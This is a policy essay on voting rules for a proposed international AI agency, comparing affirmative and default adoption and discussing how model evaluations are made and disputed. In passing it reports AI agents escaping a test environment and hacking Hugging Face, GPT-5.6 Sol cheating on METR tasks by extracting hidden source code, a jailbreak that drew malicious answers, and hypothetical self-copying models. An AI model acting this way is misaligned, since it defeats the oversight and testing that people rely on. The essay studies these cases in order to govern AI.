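# Which decisions of a proposed international AI agency could take effect by default

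## What an international AI agency would decide, and what taking effect by default means

An international AI agency is a proposed organisation of states that would set standards for, test or restrict advanced AI systems. None exists as of late November 2026, but several governments, a few hundred scientists and some research groups want one. Whatever its powers, it would need a rule for how its members vote. Under the two basic rules, a decision either waits until enough states have voted for it or takes effect by default, meaning automatically unless enough states vote it down.

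The second way is faster and harder to obstruct, so governments are unlikely to accept it for everything. An agency could use it for some decisions and keep the first way for others. No published proposal seems to sort the decisions like this, so anyone who wants to do it has to draw on treaty texts, the voting rules of older organisations and evidence about how AI systems behave. The hard constraint is that the agency needs both the United States and China to join, but can't let either paralyse it by voting no. Without either country, it would miss much of the frontier AI that it exists to govern.

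### Who has proposed what

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched a joint appeal at the United Nations in New York, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. The appeal cites recent cases of AI systems that got round testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. The signatories make three requests. Companies should write transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and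 convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The appeal is cautious throughout, including in its choice of the verb "explore". Hindustan Times pointed out that it binds nobody, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The signatories also don't ask outright for a slowdown, as The Straits Times noted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Støre gave the clearest hint of what he has in mind when he compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Anews reported the comparison in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

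Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The group reaches well beyond the Nordic countries and includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as the major countries that had not signed.

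António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the appeal on the day of its launch and urged member states to explore the institution it describes, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on undisturbed. He would rather see the European Union and the US government enforce their existing laws, with prison terms or fines in the billions for those responsible. The delays that worry Spielkamp would continue after the treaty came into force if the agency had to negotiate each of its decisions afresh.

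The idea has since gained support but has led to nothing binding. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California, has drafted treaty texts.

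On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories included France, Japan and the United Kingdom, all absent from the September list, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They committed to less on incidents, saying that they "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify them and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The American and Chinese governments again did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

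Britain may matter more than its late arrival suggests. Stanciuc wrote that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway plan to find ways for their initiatives to reinforce each other in multilateral forums, though the statement expressly creates no obligations.

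At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that they start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The United States and China have so far preferred bilateral talks. In September their officials discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, as VOA noted in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

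Neither the September appeal nor the Paris text contains a voting rule, or any description of who inside a new institution would decide what.

### The secretariat, the council and five kinds of act

Most international organisations that do technical work have a secretariat and a council. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a director-general. In an AI agency, it would run tests, read incident reports, send out inspectors and draft technical rules. The council is made up of some of the member states and supervises the secretariat. The IAEA's equivalent, the Board of Governors, has 35 members. Secretariat staff are supposed to be loyal to the organisation, while council delegates take instructions from their governments. A voting rule determines how much the secretariat can do before it needs the council's agreement.

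If the secretariat of such an agency tested a new model and reported that it could break into a well-defended company network with no human help, that report would be an evaluation finding. The secretariat might also change a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which duties or bans apply. Engineers count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. If developers had to notify the agency of every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and the secretariat lowered the figure to 10^25 so that runs a tenth as large also counted, that would be a threshold change.

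An incident classification would place an event on a scale of severity, perhaps one with four steps. An agency would have had to classify the incident in July 2026 when, according to The Straits Times, OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. A compliance finding concerns a state's conduct. For example, inspectors might discover a large data centre that a government had promised to declare but had not, and the secretariat would conclude that the government had broken the rules. An emergency restriction might follow evidence that copies of a model are spreading between machines without anyone's permission. The secretariat would order every operator to stop running the model for thirty days.

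The first four decisions have some basis in documents that governments have already signed. The Call proposes independent evaluation, common standards, shared incident reports and verification. The emergency restriction has much less basis. Under the Call, the institution would convene states once a system crossed a threshold, and the states would decide what to do next. In the Paris Declaration, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their own models. An agency that could itself order a pause would go beyond both documents.

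"Taking effect" also means different things for different decisions. An evaluation finding that takes effect becomes the agency's official view of a model. A threshold change puts new duties on developers, and an emergency restriction forbids something from the day it takes effect.

### One vote, counted under two rules

In a hypothetical vote on the threshold change by a council of 15, six states vote for it, four vote against, three abstain and two are absent.

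Under affirmative adoption, an act takes effect only if enough states vote for it. Under default adoption, it takes effect unless enough states vote against it within a fixed time, perhaps sixty days. Suppose "enough" means eight states, a majority of the whole council, and six states support lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 while four oppose it. The threshold would stay at 10^26 under affirmative adoption, because fewer than eight states support the change, but fall to 10^25 under default adoption, because fewer than eight oppose it.

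The outcomes differed because five states were silent. Let F be the number of votes in favour, A the number against and S the number of states that abstain or stay away, so that F + A + S = 15. Under affirmative adoption, the act passes if F ≥ 8. Under default adoption, it survives if A ≤ 7, or equivalently if F + S ≥ 8. Silence therefore counts against the act under affirmative adoption and for it under default adoption. If every state votes yes or no, S is zero and one side must have at least eight votes, so the two rules agree. With an odd number of seats, and a majority of all seats needed either to adopt or to block, the rules can differ only when some states are silent.

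This would matter a lot in an AI agency, because many members would have reasons to stay silent. Some would lack the experts to judge a technical question in sixty days. Others would depend on one of the great powers. Xinhua reported that participants at the Barbados summit asked for shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries access to a basic level of computing power. A government that rents its computing power from American or Chinese firms may not want to vote against either country in public. Its abstention helps the secretariat's opponents under affirmative adoption, but helps the secretariat under default adoption. Similarly, a boycott can block an act under affirmative adoption, but under default adoption it deprives the opponents of votes they need.

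The effect depends on how the agency counts votes. Many organisations count only members who are present and voting, so abstentions are ignored. An act with six votes for and four against would then be adopted under either the affirmative or the default rule. The two rules would give different results only for ties and for acts that never reach a vote. The second exception is significant because crowded agendas and postponed meetings are common in diplomacy, and an act that is never discussed would take effect under default adoption but not under affirmative adoption. The UN Security Council, which has 15 members, instead requires nine votes in favour of a resolution, so an abstention adds no more towards the nine than a vote against.

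### Who can stop an act, and who can save it

The override threshold is the number of votes needed to overturn an act that would otherwise stand. It was eight in the example, but a treaty's drafters could choose any number, and their choice would affect who holds power. In a council of n members with an override threshold of k, an act survives if at least n − k + 1 members decline to vote against it. For a council of 15, this gives the following.

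| Votes against needed to overturn | States that must hold back for the act to survive | What one state can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Stop any act |
| 8 | 8 | Neither stop nor save an act |
| 10 | 6 | Neither stop nor save an act |
| 15 | 1 | Save any act |

In the top row, every member has a unilateral block, meaning that any one state can stop or overturn an act on its own. Default adoption then has little value, because a single objection undoes it. A treaty can also give a block only to selected states, as the UN Charter does by giving the Security Council's five permanent members a veto.

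The bottom row is negative consensus, where the override threshold is every member. The World Trade Organization uses this rule for dispute reports. Members adopt a report unless all of them present agree to reject it, and the government that won the case is unlikely to agree. Negative consensus gives each member a unilateral rescue, the power to keep an act in force when all the others want it overturned. In an AI agency, the United States could use it to preserve a compliance finding against China that the rest of the council thought wrong, and China could do the same to the United States.

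The middle rows avoid both extremes, but they give the United States and China only two votes out of fifteen. With a threshold of ten, the United States would need nine other states to overturn an act, and even with China's support it would need eight more. A joint override would let the two countries overturn an act together, whatever the others thought, though neither could do so alone. A weaker concession is the delaying objection, which would let one state postpone an act for a fixed time, such as thirty days, but not stop it.

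An expiry clause makes an act lapse after a set period unless states vote to keep it, so a decision adopted by default must later win an affirmative vote. Suppose the lower compute threshold expires after ninety days unless eight states vote to renew it. It takes effect at once because only four states oppose it, with six in favour and five silent. At renewal, silence has the same effect as a vote against, so the secretariat has ninety days to find two more votes in favour.

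## A test for sorting decisions

Default adoption counts silence in an act's favour, so an agency should keep it for acts that should take effect even when many governments say nothing. Five questions help identify them. Is the act mainly a finding of fact or a political judgement? How much harm would delay do? Can the agency reverse an error? Does the act name a particular state? Does it create legal duties? No treaty lists these questions, which come from considering how each voting rule can go wrong. The answers will be mixed for many acts, so the agency also needs a way to weigh them against each other.

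### Five questions about an act

Suppose the secretariat reports that a model broke into seven of ten test networks. Other laboratories can repeat the test, and a vote of governments wouldn't change the result. If the secretariat adds that such a model should not be on sale, no experiment can settle the question, because the answer depends on how much risk people will accept for the model's benefits. Technical staff have no special claim to decide that. Drafters can sometimes split a decision that combines the two, so that the measurement takes effect by default and the judgement requires a vote.

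A new format for safety reports can wait until the council's next meeting with little harm, but an order to stop running a model that is copying itself from machine to machine can't wait, because the model may have spread too far by the time the delegates arrive.

Reversibility is harder to judge, because acting wrongly and failing to act can both have permanent effects. An agency can correct a mistaken incident classification with a public notice, but it can't give a developer back the months lost to a mistaken ban, and a government that has opened a secret data centre to inspectors can't undo the disclosure. If the agency fails to act and someone publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies.

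Governments vote differently when a decision names a particular state. A lower compute threshold applies to everyone, but a country found to have broken the rules has a reason to fight the finding whatever the evidence. Its allies and trading partners will also be under pressure to oppose the finding, so their votes will be weaker evidence of whether it is correct. Under default adoption, they would have to defend the accused state openly, because abstaining wouldn't help it. However, a wrong accusation does more damage than most errors, and default adoption would let it stand unless enough states were willing to object.

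Legal duties matter because they limit what a government can do if it disagrees. It can ignore an evaluation it thinks is mistaken, but if the act obliges it to shut down a data centre, it has to comply or break the law.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

A voting rule can block a right act or let a wrong one through. Let q be the chance that the secretariat is right, M the loss when a right act fails, and F the loss when a wrong act stands. Under affirmative adoption, states approve a right act with probability a_r and a wrong one with probability a_w. Under default adoption, they override a right act with probability o_r and a wrong one with probability o_w.

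| | Affirmative adoption | Default adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Right act (chance q) | Lose M if states don't approve it: chance 1 − a_r | Lose M if states override it: chance o_r |
| Wrong act (chance 1 − q) | Lose F if states approve it: chance a_w | Lose F if states don't override it: chance 1 − o_w |

To get the expected loss under each rule, multiply each loss by its chance and add up the column. Affirmative adoption costs q·M·(1 − a_r) + (1 − q)·F·a_w, and default adoption costs q·M·o_r + (1 − q)·F·(1 − o_w). Default adoption is better when its total is smaller. Putting the right acts on one side and the wrong acts on the other gives the condition:

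q·M·(1 − a_r − o_r) > (1 − q)·F·(1 − a_w − o_w)

The left side is the loss that default adoption avoids by letting right acts take effect when the council makes no decision. The right side is the extra loss from wrong acts that take effect in the same way. If states in the council of 15 would vote the same way under both rules, each bracket is the chance that fewer than eight vote for the act and fewer than eight vote against it.

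Two invented examples show how the balance can shift. In both, states approve 40% of right acts (a_r = 0.4) and 10% of wrong ones (a_w = 0.1). They override 5% of right acts (o_r = 0.05) and 50% of wrong ones (o_w = 0.5).

In the first example, the secretariat is right nine times in ten and the two errors are equally bad, so q = 0.9 and M = F = 1. The left side is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so default adoption is clearly better. Its expected loss per act is 0.095, compared with 0.55 under affirmative adoption, where nearly all the loss comes from right acts that don't get enough votes.

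In the second example, the secretariat is right seven times in ten, and a wrong act does ten times as much harm as failing to take a right one, so q = 0.7, M = 1 and F = 10. The left side falls to 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 and the right side rises to 0.3 × 10 × 0.4 = 1.2, so affirmative adoption is the better rule.

The choice depends on how much harm errors do as well as on accuracy. At 70% accuracy, default adoption would be better in the second example if a wrong act did less than about 3.2 times as much harm as missing a right one. With F at 10, the secretariat would need to be right about 88% of the time, and with F at 100, nearly 99%. A more effective override also favors default adoption. If states caught 80% of wrong acts instead of half, the right side of the second example would drop from 1.2 to 0.3, making default adoption the better choice.

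The five questions are rough ways of estimating these quantities. Repeatable tests tend to raise q, and they give it a clear meaning, since later work can show whether a finding was true. A political judgement may have no value of q, because governments disagree about what being right would mean. M is higher when delay is harmful or when nobody can undo the danger later. F is higher when the agency can't reverse a mistake, and usually when an act creates duties. Naming a state alters the four voting chances as well as F. Nobody can measure these quantities for an agency that doesn't exist, so the formula is most useful for identifying why two people disagree about a rule.

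### Whether states must consent to each act

The formula adds up losses across all states, so gains for fourteen countries can outweigh a loss for the fifteenth. The fifteenth may object that international law can't bind it without its consent. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, between France and Turkey, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will". Its successor, the International Court of Justice, reasoned similarly in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States. On a strict version of this view, the secretariat can publish its opinions but can't impose a duty on a state that voted no or said nothing.

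In *Against Consent*, Guzman (2012) cites both rulings as part of the tradition he attacks. He mainly objects that requiring consent protects the status quo. Suppose cleaner factories would cost a polluting country less than they would save its neighbour. The two countries together would gain, but the polluter would lose and can refuse. Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if its total gains exceed its total losses, and a Pareto improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. Requiring everyone's consent blocks any Kaldor-Hicks improvement that is not also a Pareto improvement.

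The neighbour could pay the polluter to agree, but such bargains get harder as more states take part. Guzman points out that 23 states negotiated the original post-war trade agreement, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 153 members when he wrote and could not finish the round of talks it began in 2001. He sees no reason to think that requiring consent strikes the right balance between blocking harmful rules and allowing good ones. In the formula's terms, requiring unanimity makes a_w very small but also lowers a_r.

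He is also unconvinced that consent ensures compliance. Many developing countries accepted the WTO's agreement on intellectual property because they couldn't join the organisation without it, and compliance has been a major problem. A rule that some states break can still be worth having. War crimes occur in almost every significant conflict, but prohibiting them is worthwhile if it makes them rarer.

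Guzman's remedy is milder than his title suggests, since he mostly wants states to give more weight to soft law, the nonbinding standards and recommendations that international bodies issue. This supports default adoption for test results and technical guidance more directly than for bans. But guidance can acquire legal weight. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's food-safety recommendations are not binding in themselves, but a WTO agreement lets states rely on them to justify refusing imports. The same could happen to an AI evaluation if national laws or another treaty attached consequences to it, which would make default adoption riskier than it first appeared.

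Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, has some sympathy with the case against consent but finds it one-sided because it leaves out the question of who should decide. He also worries about who benefits when consent weakens, warning of "a loss of control for all but the most powerful players" (quoted in Benvenisti and Downs, 2014, *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*).

*State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (Besson, 2016) gives the fuller defence of consent. States disagree reasonably and persistently about what the law should be, and there is no world democracy to settle their disagreements. Requiring each democratic state's consent gives its people an equal voice and gives small countries a way to resist domination by large ones. Besson denies that requiring consent must protect the status quo, because governments can act on more than self-interest.

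That answers a worry about selfish votes, but default adoption mainly deals with silence, and even a council of generous governments could have five members who never form a view. Her argument also allows only democracies to cite their lack of consent as a reason not to be bound, which an AI agency that needs China could hardly write into its voting rules.

The best reply to the consent objection is that states can agree in advance by ratifying a treaty that allows default adoption for a limited class of acts. Krisch notes that consent can come "at one remove", when states create an institution and give it power to make rules. Under the UN Charter, for example, member states accept that the Security Council can bind them on matters of peace and security. Many treaties also have a standing conference of their members, and *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* likens these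 conferences to international legislatures.

Some lawyers say that states have consented indirectly to customary law because they once accepted the process that creates it. Guzman calls this a fiction, since most states had no part in shaping that process and none can withdraw from it. An AI treaty could avoid both problems by stating its voting rule plainly and allowing members to leave.

Advance consent is also a firmer basis than treating each silence as a yes. Padmanabhan (2014), in *The Human Rights Justification for Consent*, argues that a state can't have consented to a customary rule if it didn't know the rule was forming. It would be just as doubtful that a small delegation had consented if it missed a sixty-day deadline because it had no one to read the technical annex. If the duty comes from the treaty, there is no need to treat the delegation's silence as agreement.

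How states came to sign still matters. Besson requires consent to be free, fair and informed. Benvenisti and Downs doubt that it often is, and cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to clicking "I Agree" on a software licence for fear of being left out. A country that joined an AI agency only to keep its access to advanced chips would be in that position. Benvenisti and Downs put more hope in procedures that let outsiders speak and make powerful states give reasons. For default adoption, this suggests that the secretariat should publish its evidence and answer objections before the deadline.

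The class of acts also has to be narrow enough for a parliament to know what it is ratifying. Permission to move a compute threshold up or down by a factor of ten is narrow enough, but permission to take any measure that safety requires is too broad. Padmanabhan, writing about human rights law, adds that the more consent is limited, the stronger the justification should be. By that reasoning, an agency needs a much stronger case for imposing bans by default than for publishing reports by default.

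Governments have been reluctant to use this freedom. According to Guzman, they seldom delegate lawmaking to international bodies, and the WTO decides by consensus even where its rules permit a vote. The Security Council has far more formal authority, but he cites a count of 477 resolutions under its binding powers since 1946, only 21 of them from the Cold War. With few exceptions, the resolutions targeted small, weak or unpopular states. The five permanent members had also consented in advance, but they had kept a veto.

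### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores timing. This makes default adoption look worse than it should, because under affirmative adoption even an act that eventually passes may arrive too late to do much good. But the formula makes default adoption look better than it should if an act applies while states are still considering it, because a wrong act then does harm before they can overturn it.

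It also uses the same M and F for every country. A ban might cost a country with large AI companies billions and a country with none almost nothing, so the two would disagree about the right voting rule even if they agreed on every probability.

A more serious omission is that the secretariat would behave differently under each rule. If it needs eight votes in favour, it has to consult governments, and it may drop or weaken whatever they dislike. Guzman notes that negotiators often get consent by weakening the text, so an act can pass and still lose much of its value. If the secretariat only has to avoid eight votes against, it can be bolder, and might issue acts on weaker evidence or send a controversial one to the council just before a holiday. But it could also become timid, since every override would be a public defeat and its budget would still depend on its members.

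Default adoption can lose its advantage if the easier rule leads the secretariat to issue wrong acts that it would otherwise have held back. In a third invented case, the voting chances are the same as before, M = 1 and F = 3, and the secretariat issues ten acts a year, nine right and one wrong. The total expected loss is 5.7 under affirmative adoption and 1.95 under default adoption. Each extra wrong act issued under default adoption adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the loss, so three of them raise the total to 6.45, which is more than the loss under affirmative adoption.

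Some delegates may also stop reading the secretariat's papers if an act can pass without their doing anything, and they would then be less likely to catch a wrong act. A treaty could reduce both risks by limiting how many acts may be open for objection at once and by starting the sixty days only when every member has the evidence.

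## Evaluation findings

An evaluation finding is a report of what a particular model did in a particular test. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes for testing AI, published a typical one in July 2026 about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

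An agency that ran the same test would have to decide whether to publish the result, and perhaps whether to declare that the model had crossed a danger level. Publication is suited to default adoption because it creates no duties and the agency can correct what it publishes. The declaration is less suited because it is partly a political judgement and governments may attach duties to it.

### How much depends on the method

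Even the measurement involves some judgment. In June, METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

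| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure. A government that thought the model more dangerous could argue that finding hidden source code also takes ability. It could also object to the instructions, since METR believes their wording affects how often a model cheats.

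METR considers none of these figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well be right, but the time horizon doesn't establish it. If a treaty had set the danger level at 100 hours, the model would have crossed it only if cheating counted as success.

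The secretariat's declaration that a model has crossed a danger level should take effect by default only if the treaty, or a rule adopted under it, has already fixed the test, the scoring and the cut-off. Otherwise the declaration should need an affirmative vote, though the secretariat could still publish its opinion.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. Testers connect a model to a task through a harness, a program that passes it information and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the ARC Prize foundation tested Astra in September on unfamiliar puzzle games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and 96.7% with that harness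 even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. An agency would choose the standard harness to rank models, but should probably choose the other to find out how dangerous a model could be in use.

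OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company showed how GPT-5.6 Sol performed when it kept its reasoning and condensed its conversations. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score side by side and labels the conditions. An agency could settle many disputes over method by adding a second result instead of withdrawing the first.

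### American tests of Chinese models

Such disputes are harder to settle when the testers work for a rival government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models in September 2025. In NIST's release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

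Some results in that release would survive a challenge much better than others. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for American models. A Chinese laboratory could repeat that test. But NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as American ones. That result depends on a judgment about which narratives are misleading, and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept an American agency's judgment.

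CAISI's more recent reports are more restrained. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields. CAISI (2026) then estimated each model's overall ability with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The chance that model i solves task j is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ_i is the model's ability, δ_j is the task's difficulty and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while the developer's own choice of tests suggested about two.

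CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. A Chinese delegate could still object to how CAISI weighted the results, which was to count the five fields equally. In a plain average of CAISI's published percentages, a cruder method than its own, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 20 percentage points if each field counts equally, but by about 14 if each benchmark does. The lead shrinks because three of the nine benchmarks are in mathematics, where the models are almost level, while cyber skills and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek trails by more than 30 points, have one each.

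In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the technology site The Decoder suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It pointed out that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI shows a widening one.

In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists the developer's claims next to CAISI's comments. Z.ai placed the model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI commented that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

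CAISI also disclosed test conditions that a critic would want to know. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead of through Z.ai's service, and warned that the service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. For the capability tests, it used versions of American models that the public can't get, with system-level safeguards switched off. Some results favoured Z.ai. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and probably harder to hijack than its open-weight rivals.

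The language of a test can affect its result. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

The Kimi K3 test appears to be the latest American evaluation of a Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that benchmark, while CAISI's own assessment had given it 21.4%. An agency should explain even a small difference like this before a hostile government asks about it.

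The Chinese government doesn't seem to have responded publicly to these evaluations. It has responded to a related accusation, that Chinese companies distil American models by training their own models on the outputs. The Ministry of Commerce rejected this accusation over Kimi K3, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the foreign ministry also dismissed an American intelligence advisory on distillation, as The Next Web reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

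Unofficial commentary gives some idea of how an adverse safety finding might be received in China. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) translates an American think-tank report that urges the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major model release. In their introduction, the Chinese editors described the report's security threats as material for lobbying Washington to suppress China. Chinese authorities have started to build their own safety benchmark, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

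China's silence about CAISI's tests shouldn't count as agreement. A CAISI report doesn't commit China to anything, so China has little to lose by ignoring it. If the same report became an international agency's official view unless states objected, China would have much more reason to oppose it.

A favourable finding might not reassure the US government either. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American anxiety about China's progress depends less on benchmarks than on perceived threats.

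The agency should not adopt a finding from one power's institute as its own. The secretariat could repeat the test itself or ask a team from a country that both powers accept to do so. Britain's participation in the Kimi K3 test helps guard against mistakes, but China is unlikely to see a close American ally as neutral.

Unequal access to models is another problem. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it without asking Z.ai, but METR depended on OpenAI for access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to a special version of the model for testing. If the agency tested whatever it could get, it would publish more about Chinese models than American ones, and China could fairly object. A treaty would have to secure comparable access to both countries' models before the agency's findings could stand by default.

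### Who approves the words

Governments already agree on scientific findings in advance through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write long assessment reports and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegations then approve the summary line by line, by consensus, and accept the full report without negotiating every sentence.

This makes the summary hard for governments to disown, but it also gives them power over what goes in. In Berlin in 2014, delegations removed figures from a summary on cutting emissions because they objected to how the figures grouped countries by income. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

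The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They issue an annual report without asking governments to approve the text. This gives governments less reason to feel bound by the report's conclusions, but it also prevents delegations from negotiating to remove sentences.

The second approach suits evaluation findings better. An IPCC summary covers a whole field of research and appears once every several years, whereas an evaluation finding concerns one product, usually from a company whose home government takes part in the decision. That government will often defend its company, even though the finding, unlike some of the IAEA's nuclear conclusions, doesn't accuse a state of breaking a promise. If every line had to be approved by consensus, that government could block the wording on its own.

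The speed of publication also matters. UK AISI and CAISI published their first Kimi K3 results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. If diplomats had had to negotiate each sentence, the results would probably have come out after anyone could download the model.

### Publishing by default, with dissents attached

Under a workable rule, the secretariat would send a draft finding to the developer and every member state. The draft would specify the exact model version, harness, prompts, number of runs and scoring rules. Recipients would have a fixed time to comment, perhaps 21 days. The secretariat would then publish the finding with any dissent from a government or the developer, along with its own reply. It would publish on schedule even if some recipients hadn't responded, and nobody outside the secretariat could rewrite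 the text.

The council could send a finding back to the testers only if enough members voted to do so and stated a fault of method in writing. Faults would include testing the wrong version of a model, departing from the announced procedure, or giving one country's models a better harness without disclosing it. Possible damage to a national industry would not be a reason to send a finding back. Disagreement with a reasonable choice, such as how to weight five fields, would go in a dissent. For example, DeepSeek could have attached its own results to CAISI's eight-month estimate, and readers could have compared the two sets of tests.

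Some delegates would still present political objections as technical ones, since every test involves choices that somebody can dispute. The treaty could limit this by allowing each finding to be sent back for a repeat test only once, with a deadline for that test. The secretariat would then publish the finding, including both results if they differed.

A 21-day comment period would sometimes be too long. If the secretariat had circulated the Kimi K3 results on 23 July, the period would have ended on 13 August, more than two weeks after the planned release of the weights. The treaty could allow a shorter period, perhaps three days, when a developer is about to take an irreversible step. The secretariat would then have to label the finding preliminary and reopen it for comment after publication.

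Hazardous details would go into a restricted annex, which could hold working attack code, successful jailbreaks and unpublished test questions. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee similarly issued a public report on Chinese models with a classified annex.

However, an annex makes findings harder to check. CAISI keeps the tasks in its software test private, and an agency would want to do the same so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. But a government that can't see the tasks has to trust the people who wrote them. The secretariat could let a few technical experts from each council member inspect the annex on its premises, and let the developer see whatever it needed to respond to the finding, though each extra reader would make a leak more likely.

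### Secrets, security and reputations

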